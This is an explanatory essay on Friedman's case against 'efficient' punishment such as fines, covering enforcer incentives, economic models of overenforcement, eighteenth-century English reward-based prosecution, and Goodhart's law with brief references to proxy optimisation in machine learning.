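# When the Efficient Solution Makes Things Worse: Friedman's Argument on Punishment and Cases from Policy and AI

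## What makes a solution efficient, and what counts as a worse outcome

In economics, an efficient solution is the one that achieves a given result at the lowest total cost to everyone. Such a solution can still leave people worse off, because people change their behaviour when the rules change, and the calculation often leaves this out. For example, the law-and-economics scholar David D. Friedman, son of Milton Friedman, argued that penalties that cost society little, such as fines, give those who impose them a reason to punish too much. Governments face a similar problem when they set performance targets, as do machine-learning researchers when they train systems to earn a high score.

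### Whose costs count

The economic meaning of "efficient" differs from the everyday one mainly in that it counts everyone's costs. Suppose a bus company cancels every second evening bus and saves £1,000 a week. Its managers will probably call this efficient. But if the passengers who now wait longer would together have paid £1,500 a week to keep the buses, the cancellation has raised total costs by £500 a week.

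The UK Treasury makes the same distinction in *The Green Book 2026*, its manual for officials who appraise public spending. Officials must separate social costs from costs to public budgets. For example, building works that disrupt shops and households impose a social cost even though no department pays for it. Officials also need to define whose costs count. The Treasury counts those of United Kingdom residents, with a few exceptions, and counting a different group can change which option has the lowest total cost.

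A payment from one person to another is not in itself a net cost to society, because the recipient gains what the payer loses. Suppose a town wants to keep parked cars out of a loading bay. It can fine offenders £50, or it can make them attend a class that takes up an afternoon they value at £50. Drivers who care only about their own loss dislike the two equally, so both penalties should keep the bay equally clear. The town receives the £50 fine, so the driver's loss and the town's gain cancel, leaving only the cost of issuing the ticket, say £5. Nobody receives the driver's lost afternoon, and the town must also pay an instructor, say £20 per offender. The class therefore costs society £70 per offender, while the fine costs £5. Friedman calls a penalty like the fine an "efficient punishment" because its total social cost is low relative to the cost the offender bears.

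The Treasury lists fines as economic transfers, along with taxes, grants and subsidies. According to *The Green Book 2026*, transfers do not "in themselves" make society better or worse off, but they usually have effects that do. These effects matter here because the £5 in the example is the cost of one ticket and doesn't account for how many tickets the town will write once it keeps the money.

### Fixed behaviour and changed behaviour

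A rule's effect if everybody carries on as before can differ from its effect after everybody has adjusted to it. Friedman's *Law's Order*, an introduction to the economics of law, gives the example of legislators who propose life imprisonment for armed robbery. If robbers go on behaving as they did, the change keeps the same people in prison for longer. But if life is also the maximum sentence for murder, a robber who kills his victim now risks no additional punishment and removes a witness.

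The example shows the direction of one incentive but not its size. A life sentence would presumably also deter some people from robbery altogether, so deaths could rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. Only evidence about actual robbers could settle that. But the reasoning does show that an answer is incomplete if it assumes behaviour stays the same.

The people who enforce a rule respond to it too, as well as the people it is aimed at. In the town with the loading bay, drivers may park elsewhere, and traffic wardens may patrol wherever tickets are easiest to write. The Treasury tells officials to check whether performance targets or payment by results would encourage people to "game the system". This is sound advice, but it is easier to follow when somebody has already seen such gaming happen.

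### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

Many of these responses involve a measurement. The true objective is the outcome somebody wants, such as children who read well. Because reading ability is hard to observe directly, a school authority relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example from science, where institutions count citations because it is extremely hard to quantify how good a scientist is.

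How much harm a faulty proxy does depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard someone or something searches for options that score well on it. A head teacher who glances at test scores once a year applies little pressure. A ministry that ties salaries to them applies a lot, as does a computer program that compares a million candidates and keeps the best. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the problem matters more as more optimisation power is directed at the proxy, and is therefore especially serious for artificial intelligence.

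Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the true objective once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

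### Plateau and reversal

The familiar wording describes what happens to the measure and leaves open what happens to the thing people care about. In a plateau, further optimisation of the proxy stops improving the true objective. In a reversal, it makes the true objective worse. Some invented figures for a school that adds weekly hours of test practice show both:

| Hours of test practice a week | Test score (proxy) | Reading ability (true objective) |
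|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 82 | 60 |
| 6 | 90 | 54 |
| 8 | 95 | 45 |

Between two and four hours, the score rises by 12 points and reading does not change. Beyond four hours, the score keeps rising but reading declines, perhaps because practice papers have replaced books.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the plateau "weak" and the reversal "strong" Goodhart's law, and they show that a simple model can produce either. Each option has a true value and a proxy score, which is the true value plus an error. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest scores, and the outcome is measured by their average true value. In one version, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which very large errors are rare. As selection tightens, the average true value rises and then levels off. In another version, the errors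 follow a power law, which makes enormous errors far more common, and the average rises and then drops sharply. Almost every option that passes a very high cut-off in this version does so because of a huge error in its favour, and a high true value hardly helps.

Selecting options by a proxy can be unsafe even when the proxy closely matches the objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for the more dangerous kind of error. Under this rule, even with a correlation of 0.99, it is not safe to select fewer than about the top 14% of options. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

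Still, selecting on an imperfect proxy need not lead to a plateau or a reversal. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which true values and errors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the true values vary more than the errors. As selection tightens, the correlation between score and true value among the remaining options shrinks towards zero. The proxy stops being a good measure, in keeping with the adage, but the average true value keeps rising without limit. They call this case "benign". Their formula implies that if the errors are independent of the true values and have a quarter of the variance, raising the minimum proxy score by one point eventually raises the average true value by about 0.8 points.

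Overfitting is the version of the reversal that machine-learning researchers know best. A model fits its training data more and more closely while doing worse on new data. The fit to the training data is the proxy, and performance on new data is the true objective. Suppose someone fits a curve to ten slightly inaccurate measurements. A gently bending curve misses most of the points by a little but predicts an eleventh tolerably well. A curve just flexible enough to pass through all ten may swing wildly between them, because it fits the measurement errors as well as the pattern.

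The comparison with overfitting is useful because it shows that a reversal requires no cheating or bad faith. But it is incomplete because teachers, drivers and wardens, unlike the ten data points, react to being measured. Overfitting also has exceptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that today's neural networks usually perform best when they are very large and fit their training data perfectly, and that error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. So pushing a proxy far enough tends to make things worse, but does not always do so.

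One simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang does include a reaction. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown, and the measure used to choose among versions of the program underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best version reached a true satisfaction of 56,539 on the simulation's arbitrary scale. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, reached a true satisfaction of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, which seems right because they chose the size of the mistake themselves. But it does show how a gap between measured and true satisfaction that looks tolerable across all versions can become enormous for the version with the highest measured score.

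### Worse than what?

In the school's table, six hours of practice give a reading score of 54, which is lower than the 60 reached with fewer hours but higher than the 50 of a school that does no test practice. At eight hours, the score is below both. Suppose that two hours a week of ordinary reading lessons would have cost the same as two hours of test practice and produced a score of 65. Then even the best result in the table is worse than an available alternative, although practice has not yet begun to lower scores at that point.

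"Worse" can therefore mean worse than the best point reached along the way, worse than doing nothing, or worse than the available alternative, and evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. A critic who shows only that results fell from their peak has shown that somebody should have stopped earlier, but not that they should never have started. Stopping at the peak is also a real option only for someone who can recognise it in time, which a school that sees only test scores can't do.

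Conditions can change even when a policymaker does nothing. In *The Green Book 2026*, the Treasury calls the do-nothing baseline "business as usual" and warns officials that the phrase does not mean that nothing happens. People and public bodies keep pursuing their aims, and existing arrangements carry their own costs. If the school was about to lose its best reading teacher and reading scores would have slipped to 42 anyway, then eight hours of practice and a score of 45 are better than doing nothing, even though pupils read worse than they used to. Comparing scores before and after would make the practice look harmful when it had helped. The Treasury also wants a shortlist of around five options, including business as usual, so that decision makers don't compare a proposal only with inaction.

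Even the technical terms "strong" and "weak" don't show which of these comparisons is meant, because papers define them differently. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law model, the true value falls from its peak back to the average of options picked at random, so extreme optimisation ends up no better or worse than none. In another of their models, the worst options have the largest errors in their favour, and the true value falls without limit. They call both results "strong". Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's formal definitions, only a fall to the lowest possible value is strong, and the fall back to the random average would count as weak.

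### The objection that it was never efficient

Some defenders of efficiency deny that an efficient solution can make things worse. They define efficiency as the rate at which someone turns resources into what they want. A school that drills its pupils until they read badly, they argue, has wasted time and money, because it got less of what it wanted. On this view, the school either pursued the wrong goal or failed to count some of the losses. These defenders would also include stability, spare capacity and uncertainty about one's own goals in the calculation.

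Much of this objection is correct. If efficiency means the least total cost to everyone, then a plan whose full costs exceed those of a rival with the same result was never efficient. The objection also improves criticism, because critics must name the cost that was left out. Complaints about "efficiency" are very often complaints about a goal the critic does not share, such as a company's profit. Low cost does not in itself make an outcome worse.

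The objection can only be applied after the results are known. The official choosing between the £50 fine and the class has only estimates, usually based on how people behave now, so telling her to pick the option that will turn out to be efficient doesn't help her decide. And if every bad result only proves that the solution wasn't truly efficient, no result could ever count against choosing by calculated cost, and the claim is true by definition.

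A defender can rightly reply that she should include her uncertainty in the estimate. This helps up to a point, but gathering more information uses resources, and nobody can put a figure on a response they haven't thought of. The errors are also unlikely to cancel out, because costs that are hard to count are the most likely to be left out. Choosing the option that looks cheapest makes this worse. Suppose ten plans would each cost £100,000, and the estimates are wrong by up to £20,000 in either direction. The plan that looks cheapest is the one whose cost is most underestimated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same point about AI models, that stronger selection on a proxy favours models with a larger gap between the proxy and the goal.

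When someone chooses a solution in advance, "efficient" can only mean cheapest under stated assumptions about what people will do. The £50 fine is efficient if wardens keep writing tickets as they do now, but whether they will is a separate question.

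## Friedman's argument against efficient punishment

Friedman's argument is about whether the wardens will behave as before once tickets bring in money. Friedman, a professor emeritus at Santa Clara Law, argues against the view that courts should fine every offender who can pay. He made the argument to fellow economists in *Why Not Hang Them All: The Virtues of Inefficient Punishment*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Friedman, 1999), and later restated it for general readers in a short Substack post, *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*.

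### Becker's case for fines

That view owes most to the economist Gary Becker, who published his model of crime in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of the essay, asks how much enforcement and punishment would make society's total loss from crime as small as possible. Offenders in the model respond to incentives as other people do. Someone commits an offence if it offers him more than he could get by using his time and money in other ways, so offences fall when conviction becomes likelier or punishment harsher. Becker writes the total loss, L, as

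L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

Here O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do to victims minus what offenders gain from them. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, and p is the share of offences that end in a conviction. The cost of the punishment to each convicted offender, in money, is f, and multiplying f by b gives the total cost to everyone. With 1,000 offences, a 10% chance of conviction, a punishment that costs the offender $10,000 and a b of 2.5, the last term is $2.5 million. If b is zero, so is the last term.

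Becker puts b at about zero for fines, close to one for torture and above one for imprisonment. Offenders respond to f, not b, so replacing prison with an equally unpleasant fine removes the last term without weakening deterrence. He concludes that society is better off if courts use fines whenever feasible.

Becker also favours fines because they can compensate victims, whereas prison makes victims pay again as taxpayers. Setting fines also requires less knowledge. If catching and convicting offenders cost nothing, the right fine would equal the harm done by one more offence. If every offender is caught but catching them is costly, the fine should cover that cost as well. To set prison terms, a court would also need to know how strongly offenders respond to longer sentences. Becker cites the bitter disputes over capital punishment as a sign of how hard that is to learn.

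The main limit on fines is that some offenders can't pay them. In one study Becker cites, about half the people convicted of misdemeanours couldn't pay. For crimes such as murder, the harm exceeds anything the offender owns. Becker would let people pay in instalments, and would use prison and other penalties only to make up for what they still couldn't pay.

In the formula, offenders respond to punishment, but society chooses p, f and b to minimise the loss. Police officers, judges and voters have no interests of their own. Becker suggests in passing that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century governments may have combined harsh sentences with low conviction rates because of political pressure to limit police spending, but he leaves this pressure out of his calculation of the best policy.

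Friedman had used the same reasoning himself. *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?* (Friedman, 1993) gives an example in which each offence costs its victim $1,000, and catching and punishing the offender costs half the amount of the penalty. At a penalty of $1,000 there are 100 offences a year, and enforcement costs $50,000. Raising the penalty to $1,100 cuts offences to 50 and enforcement costs to $27,500. Each of the 50 deterred offenders would have gained up to $100 more than the victim lost, so deterring them costs society up to $5,000. The higher penalty is still worthwhile because it saves $22,500 in enforcement.

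The results in this example depend only on how offenders react to the penalty. In a footnote, Friedman adds that a full calculation should also include innocent people convicted under stricter enforcement and new government powers used for worse purposes. His case against efficient punishment is largely about harms of this kind.

### The ratio of total cost to the offender's cost

Friedman compares punishments by dividing the total cost of each by its cost to the offender, the same ratio as Becker's b. In *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*, he puts the ratio at zero for a fine, about one for execution or flogging, and substantially more than one for prison. The invented figures below compare four penalties that an offender dislikes equally. A minus sign means that other people gain.

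| Punishment | Cost to the offender | Cost to everyone else | Total cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | 2.5 |
| Flogging | $10,000 | about 0 | about $10,000 | about 1 |
| Prison labour that earns $3,000 more than the prison costs | $10,000 | −$3,000 | $7,000 | 0.7 |
| Fine | $10,000 | −$10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Execution has a ratio of about one because the criminal loses his life and the hangman's pay is trivial by comparison. That figure covers only the execution itself. In *Different Arguments*, another Substack post, Friedman concedes that executing people is not currently cheap in the United States, because opposition to the death penalty has produced long and elaborate procedures. His 1993 article adds that execution might be a very inefficient punishment if many people were unhappy to know that the state had executed someone. So the ratio depends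 on the procedure around a punishment and, as with any efficiency calculation, on whose costs are counted.

The ratio, like the £5 cost of a parking ticket, describes only a single punishment. It doesn't show whether the person punished has done anything wrong.

### How a cheap punishment can spread

A low ratio means that somebody other than the offender gains from the punishment, or at least pays little for it, most clearly when the punishment is a fine. Anyone who gains and can also influence whom the courts punish, or what counts as a crime, has a reason to want more punishment even when it deters nobody. An officer might look for cars that would bring in money if stopped, or a mayor might tell the police chief to concentrate on offences that raise revenue. Punishment can then spread to trivial offences and to innocent people. Friedman's modern example is civil forfeiture, which lets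 American police seize property they connect with a crime.

Friedman presents this as a correction to economists' method. Economists who study law judge rules by the incentives those rules create, so they should also consider the incentives of whoever collects the fine. He says he too had overlooked this.

The argument can fail at several points. If fines go to the national treasury, an officer gains nothing by writing more tickets, although the treasury may press for more fines. Officers who would profit may be unable to persuade a court to convict an innocent person. They may also be honest, or afraid of getting caught.

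Execution needs a slightly different argument, because ordinarily nobody profits from it. In *Different Arguments*, Friedman says the danger is that it costs the people who decide on it little. He accepts that cheap punishments would be a pure benefit under benevolent philosopher-kings, but argues that real decision makers are likely to decide badly when most of the burden falls on somebody else, as it does on the person executed. Prison costs the public money, which gives a government some reason to ask whether it needs to lock up another person.

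Taking fine revenue away from the police would therefore solve only part of the problem. They would no longer gain from an additional fine, but imposing one would still cost them very little. An inefficient punishment such as prison restrains an enforcer only if enough of its cost falls on that enforcer. A judge whose court does not pay for the prison may hardly notice the expense.

### How many wrongful cases cancel the saving

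Suppose that the courts convict 100 offenders a year and replace the prison sentence in the table with the fine. Each offender loses $10,000 either way, and the total cost of punishment falls from $2.5 million to zero. The whole saving goes to the government, which used to spend $1.5 million on prison and now collects $1 million in fines. This gives officials a reason to want more convictions.

Now suppose the police keep the fines and start bringing cases against innocent people. Each wrongful case uses up $6,000 in police and court time, lawyers' fees and the defendant's lost working days. The $10,000 fine does not add to this total because it only transfers money from the defendant to the police. Economists call the effort people put into capturing existing wealth "rent-seeking". *David Friedman's Law's Order*, a review of Friedman's book by the American think tank CEI, uses the term for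 the danger he describes.

At $6,000 each, 417 wrongful cases cost $2,502,000 and cancel the saving. With 100 such cases a year, society is still $1.9 million better off than it was under the prison system that the fines replaced, while with 600 it is $1.1 million worse off. Even one wrongful case makes the result worse than a system of fines in which the police have no interest in the money, but that system may not be available.

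A figure of 417 means more than four innocent people prosecuted for every guilty one, which is a lot. But this figure depends on counting a fine on an innocent person as a harmless transfer, which many people would reject. If the innocent person's $10,000 counts as a loss and the police's gain counts for nothing, each wrongful case costs $16,000 and the figure falls to 157. Wrongful fines may also weaken deterrence, because people who expect to be fined whatever they do have less reason to obey the law. Any additional crime would lower the figure further.

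The example does not show that the police would bring close to this many cases. If they pay $4,000 of the $6,000 themselves, each successful case leaves them with a profit of $6,000, so self-interest alone would give them no reason to stop at 417. They would stop when the remaining cases became too hard to win, when they felt it was wrong to continue, or when their superiors intervened. One police force might bring five wrongful cases a year and another a thousand, depending on how much of its budget comes from fines and how closely the courts examine its evidence.

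Friedman's reasoning therefore shows the direction of the incentive, but whether fines are worse than prison depends on how strongly enforcers respond to it. If they respond weakly, Becker's recommendation still holds, though its benefit is somewhat smaller.

### Organ transplants and convict roads

Friedman takes his most extreme example from "The Jigsaw Man", a science-fiction story by Larry Niven. He dates it to 1971, when it appeared in Niven's collection *All the Myriad Ways*, but it was first published in 1967 in Harlan Ellison's anthology *Dangerous Visions*. In the story, the state executes criminals and gives their organs to patients who need transplants. Friedman treats this as a solution to Becker's problem of offenders who can't pay. The criminal gives up his organs instead of money, and if the court would have executed him anyway, he loses nothing more. Others may gain more than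 he loses, in which case the ratio falls below zero.

But everyone who might one day need a transplant now has a reason to support the death penalty for more and more crimes, and by the end of the story it applies to dangerous driving.

Becker had considered a ratio below zero in his footnotes. Each punished offence then brings a net gain, so his calculation resembles a firm's. He notes that the best policy in this case is one under which crime pays, meaning that offenders earn more, at the margin, than they could in less risky legal work. So even a planner with no selfish motive would accept some additional crime for the gains from punishing it.

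Niven's story is a thought experiment, and its ending is not inevitable. Voters in his world might need a kidney, but they might also be convicted of a traffic offense, so they would have to weigh one risk against the other. The incentive to extend the death penalty would be strongest if most voters felt sure that they would not be convicted themselves.

Friedman's other example came from an opponent in an online argument. Friedman had proposed that offenders who could not pay a fine should work it off, perhaps with three years of prison labour instead of five years in a cell. The offender would be no worse off, and his work might cover the cost of the prison. The opponent replied that the colonial powers in Africa had done this. When they wanted a road built, they found an excuse to arrest and convict local people and sentenced them to build it. Friedman admits that his opponent's argument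 was better economics than his own.

He names no colony, date or source, so the story is weak as evidence. A historian could test it by checking whether convictions rose in districts where a government was about to build a road, and fell once the work was done, without a matching change in crime. The story still adds to the example of the fine, because convict labour gives enforcers a reason to pursue people who own nothing. The police have little to gain from fining them, but even the poorest person can usually work.

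### Rewards for convictions in eighteenth-century England

Better evidence comes from England. The 1999 article cites an Icelandic saga, a history of criminal justice in Paris before the Revolution, and Ruth Paley's study of London's "thief-takers", who caught criminals for reward. Friedman had already used Paley's study in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* (Friedman, 1995). England then had no professional police or public prosecutors. The victim usually brought the case, and received no damages if the court hanged the offender or transported him to the colonies. Many victims therefore saw little point in prosecuting, and the government offered substantial rewards for convictions for some serious crimes.

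Critics soon alleged that people were framing others for crimes that had never happened. Some reward-seekers reportedly talked others into committing a crime in order to turn them in. In one such case, the prosecutors who had set up the offence stood to gain £120. Jurors knew that witnesses expected a share of the reward and gave less weight to their testimony, so the rewards may also have made some guilty people harder to convict.

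The government largely abandoned the rewards in the early 1750s, and from 1752 courts could reimburse prosecutors' expenses instead. This reduced the opportunity for profit but did not remove it. In the nineteenth century, critics accused police officers of conspiring with attorneys to convict people. The attorneys allegedly claimed more from the court than the case had cost them and passed some of the money to the police.

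These accusations support Friedman's claim that enforcers who profit from convictions will look for more of them, though they are not evidence of how many innocent people the courts convicted. Friedman points out that entrapment might have reduced crime overall by making criminals less willing to trust each other. The government paid the rewards, and the punishment was often hanging, which has a ratio of about one. An enforcer can therefore profit from a conviction even when the punishment itself produces no gain for anyone. The ratio is only a rough guide to the incentive, and asking what the enforcer receives is more useful.

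Transportation comes closer to an efficient punishment, because the convict's labour helped to pay for it. Merchants paid the sheriff for each felon, shipped the felons to America and sold them as indentured servants for a term of years. Once transportation was widely available, punishment became harsher for some offenders. For many felonies, defendants could claim "benefit of clergy", which had once protected priests from execution but by 1706 was open to any defendant. Courts usually branded these offenders on the thumb and released them. After the Transportation Act of 1718, they sent many of them overseas for seven years instead.

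Friedman's argument would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that Parliament thought a branded thumb too mild for a serious theft. Transportation was a mercy for other convicts, since the Crown often pardoned people sentenced to hang on condition that they went to the colonies.

The courts also did not hang everyone they could, even though hanging was cheap. Theft from a house became a capital crime when the goods were worth forty shillings, and juries sometimes valued them at thirty-nine, in one case for jewellery that the owners had valued at more than £300. Friedman cites figures from the historian J. M. Beattie showing that juries convicted fewer than 40% of people charged with capital property crimes on the capital charge, and that only about 40% of people convicted of capital felonies were hanged. Together, these imply that fewer than 16% of those charged with a capital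 property crime were hanged. Jurors paid nothing for a hanging, but many were evidently reluctant to cause one, so people do not always impose a punishment freely when they bear none of its cost.

An enforcer's gain can also be useful. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), which discusses a later book by Friedman on unusual legal systems, English prosecutors usually accepted a payment from the offender to settle the case once a trial was under way. Such a payment works like a fine that goes straight to the enforcer. It could tempt someone to accuse an innocent person, but it also gave real victims a reason to bring cases that would otherwise have earned them nothing. If thieves would otherwise have gone unprosecuted, paying enforcers could have been better than not paying them, even with some false accusations.

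## Models of self-interested enforcers, and objections to Friedman

Friedman made his case mostly through examples and stories. Two economic models formalize parts of it by calculating how much enforcement people would supply if convictions brought in money. Both show that fines can give enforcers bad incentives, but neither supports all his claims.

### Private enforcers who keep the fines

Becker and the economist George Stigler proposed letting private firms investigate crimes, prosecute the suspects and keep the fines. A firm that lost its case would pay the defendant's legal costs. In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974; final version in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, 1975), Landes and Posner asked how much enforcement such firms would supply.

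In their basic model, many firms compete, the first to convict an offender keeps the fine, and courts convict only the guilty. New firms enter until the average cost of a conviction rises to equal the fine.

Suppose that catching 5% of offenders costs $500 per conviction, catching 10% costs $1,000 and catching 20% costs $2,000, because the remaining offenders are harder to find. With a fine of $1,000, firms expand until they catch 10%. If the legislature doubles the fine, they expand until they catch 20%. An efficient government could instead use the higher fine to catch only 5% of offenders while keeping the average penalty per offender the same as before.

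| Fine | Enforcer | Share of offenders caught | Average penalty per offence | Enforcement cost per offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Private firms | 10% | $100 | $100 |
| $2,000 | Private firms | 20% | $400 | $400 |
| $2,000 | Government that keeps the average penalty at $100 | 5% | $100 | $25 |

The number of convictions might still fall, even though the share of offenders the firms catch always rises with the fine. If the higher penalty reduced offences from 1,000 to 400, the firms would convict 80 people instead of 100.

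Landes and Posner explain this by comparing the fine to a price. In most markets, a higher price means that buyers value a product more, so firms should make more of it. But a fine is often high to make up for the many offenders who escape, so that the government can spend less on catching people. Private firms respond to the fine as they would to any other price and spend the money that the high fine was supposed to save.

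The legislature could reduce the waste by lowering the fine. But even at the best fine for private enforcement, firms catch a larger share of offenders than is efficient. Landes and Posner call this the overenforcement theorem. It does not apply where the offender's identity is obvious, as in most breaches of contract, because no offenders escape and the penalty does not have to be raised to make up for them. A monopoly would overenforce less than competing firms, since it would take into account that convicting more people leaves fewer offenders to fine.

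A police department that keeps its fines has much the same incentive as these firms, so the theorem supports Friedman. It also shows that enforcement can be excessive even if everyone convicted is guilty. But Landes and Posner compare private firms with an ideal public enforcer, and stress that they have not shown that real public agencies are better.

The model also helps explain how punishment spreads to trivial offences. Laws usually forbid more than legislators intended, because nobody can foresee every case. Police can overlook minor traffic violations, whereas a firm paid per conviction would prosecute whenever the fine exceeded its costs. Landes and Posner suggest that legislatures may keep agencies' budgets small for a similar reason. The US tax authority had repeatedly told Congress that more enforcement spending would bring in far more than it cost, but Congress had repeatedly refused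 to fund it. This limit would not apply to an agency that could spend the fines it collected.

Landes and Posner are less worried than Friedman about the risk to innocent people. They accept that a private enforcer might invent an offence, frame someone for a real one or encourage a crime in order to prosecute it. But they expect framing to be a poor investment, since a true case is usually easier to prove than a false one. They also point out that public officers do these things too, and they see no good reason to expect private enforcers to do them more often. The accusations against English reward-seekers suggest that framing people could pay if the reward was large enough, though they don't show how often it did.

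### An official who overvalues the budget

*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) gives a formal proof of Becker's advice to use fines whenever feasible. The proof assumes that the authorities catch the same share of offenders when a larger fine replaces part of a prison term.

Dittmann (2006), in *The Optimal Use Of Fines And Imprisonment If Governments Don't Maximize Welfare*, drops this assumption. His model has three variables: how severe the punishment is, whether it is a fine or prison, and how likely the authorities are to detect an offender. A government official chooses the likelihood of detection and gives the government's budget more weight than it has in social welfare. Dittmann asks which type of punishment is best for society, given how this official will respond.

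For serious crimes, the best punishment is prison alone, even if the offender could pay a fine. Once the model includes the cost of running prisons, the best punishment is a prison term plus a fine no larger than the cost of the term. If a term costs the government $75,000, the fine can be at most $75,000, so the government never profits from the conviction. For less serious crimes, fines without prison remain best.

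An example with invented figures, not Dittmann's, shows how this can happen. Suppose police can catch either 40% of offenders, which results in 100 crimes a year, or 60%, which results in 20. The punishment is either a $50,000 fine or a prison term that offenders dislike as much as the fine and that costs the government $75,000. For simplicity, the example ignores policing costs.

| Effect on the government's budget | 40% caught, 100 crimes | 60% caught, 20 crimes |
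|---|---|---|
| Fines | +$2.0 million | +$0.6 million |
| Prison | −$3.0 million | −$0.9 million |

With fines, the budget is $1.4 million better off if the police catch fewer offenders, because there are more crimes to punish. With prison, it is $2.1 million better off if they catch more. Suppose each crime costs victims $30,000 more than offenders gain from it, and the official values a dollar in the budget three times as much as a dollar anywhere else. He will choose to catch 40% of offenders if the punishment is a fine and 60% if it is prison.

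The fine then leaves society with 100 crimes and a loss of $3 million. Prison leaves it with 20 crimes, which cost $600,000, and 12 prisoners, whose punishment costs them and the government $1.5 million. The total is $2.1 million, so prison is better. If each crime did only $10,000 of net harm, the fine would cost society $1 million and prison $1.7 million, so the fine would be better. In both versions, fines would work best with an official who cared equally about everyone's money, and this would also be the best result overall. He would choose 60%, and society would lose only $600,000 from the more serious crime. Fines are therefore worse than prison in this example only if society can't get such an official.

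In an earlier working paper, *Crime and Punishment: On the Optimality of Imprisonment although Fines are Feasible*, Dittmann has citizens vote on the punishment before the government decides how much effort to put into detection. If the crime does great harm, they vote unanimously for prison, even though it is more expensive than fines, because they expect the government to make a worse decision about detection under fines.

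Dittmann's result supports Friedman's central point that an inefficient punishment can be better than an efficient one once enforcers respond to it. But the result applies only to serious crimes. In the model, fines remain best for lesser offences, which are the subject of many of Friedman's worries, such as towns using traffic stops to raise money. The official can choose how likely the authorities are to detect offenders but not whom to punish, so the model does not test Friedman's claim that profit leads to false accusations. In the invented example, the harm comes from too little enforcement, because the official wants to keep a supply of people to fine.

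Dittmann suggests that his model could explain why so many countries require prison sentences for serious crimes. Such laws are weak evidence for the model because other explanations also fit them. Garoupa and Mungan (2019), in *Optimal Imprisonment and Fines with Non-Discriminatory Sentences*, show that when wealth varies and courts can't tailor each sentence to it, imprisoning people who could still pay a larger fine can be efficient. Their argument doesn't depend on officials being selfish. Another possible explanation is that voters think murderers deserve prison.

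### How wrongful punishment weakens deterrence

If courts sometimes punish innocent people, obeying the law carries a risk too. Let p be the chance of punishment for someone who commits an offence, q the chance for someone who does not, and f the size of the penalty. Committing the offence costs p × f on average, and obeying the law costs q × f. The deterrent is the difference:

(p − q) × f

If the fine is $10,000 and the chance of punishment is 50% for the guilty and 10% for the innocent, the guilty pay $5,000 on average and the innocent pay $1,000. The deterrent is the difference, $4,000, rather than the $5,000 it would be if innocent people were never punished. A legislature could restore it to $5,000 by raising the fine to $12,500, but innocent people would then pay $1,250 on average. If punishing innocent people were so profitable for the police that both chances became 30%, no fine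 would deter anyone.

Hylton (2018), in *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, argues that corrupt enforcement has this effect in two ways, because officers who go after innocent people may also leave guilty ones alone. If this changed the chances in the example to 40% for the guilty and 20% for the innocent, the deterrent would fall to $2,000. Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, draws on Friedman's 1999 article and treats enforcers as self-interested.

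He uses this to explain why prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The rule lets some guilty people go free, but it can still strengthen deterrence by protecting the innocent. Suppose a stricter standard of proof lowers the chance of punishment from 50% to 45% for the guilty and from 10% to 2% for the innocent. The deterrent then rises from $4,000 to $4,300. If the standard instead lowered the chance for the guilty to 40%, the deterrent would fall to $3,800, so the effect depends on how well courts can tell the guilty from the innocent.

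The formula applies to mistakes that only an innocent person can suffer, such as a speeding ticket for a driver who wasn't speeding, but not to charges that police invent against drivers at random. A speeding driver runs the same risk of an invented charge as everyone else, on top of the risk of a genuine ticket, so invented charges give him no reason to speed. Seizing a traveller's cash without good reason may therefore be very unjust but do little to encourage speeding or burglary.

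### What the cost ratio leaves out

Critics object that Friedman offers no evidence about deterrence. He calls the offender's cost the "amount of deterrence", and the ratio of total cost to the offender's cost seems to measure what it costs to deter crime with a given punishment. But the number of crimes that a five-year sentence or a $10,000 fine prevents is an empirical question that can't be answered by calculating costs.

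To compare punishments without that number, Friedman needs only to assume that two punishments an offender dislikes equally will deter him equally. This can be tested, but the punishments have to be matched carefully. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2016) compared a fine with a tedious task in a laboratory game about stealing. To make the two equivalent, they based the fine on what participants were willing to pay to avoid the task. Courts don't have this measure for the people they sentence.

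The assumption can also fail because people care about where the money goes. *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (2022) reports an experiment in which potential offenders faced the same fine and chance of detection whether the enforcers or society received the money. The results suggest that fines deterred people more when the enforcers received them. If this holds outside the laboratory, letting police keep fines has an advantage that Friedman's argument omits. But the comparison held the chance of detection constant, so it doesn't test whether real police would misuse the money.

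Hylton questions the other side of the comparison because he thinks some offenders hardly mind prison, either because their lives outside are already dangerous or because they can learn criminal skills there. For them, a prison sentence is equivalent to a fine of zero, or even a reward. His evidence is largely anecdotal, such as a former prison doctor's rough estimate that a third of prisoners preferred life inside. If he is right about even some offenders, prison is worse value than its ratio suggests, since taxpayers pay for sentences that do not deter them.

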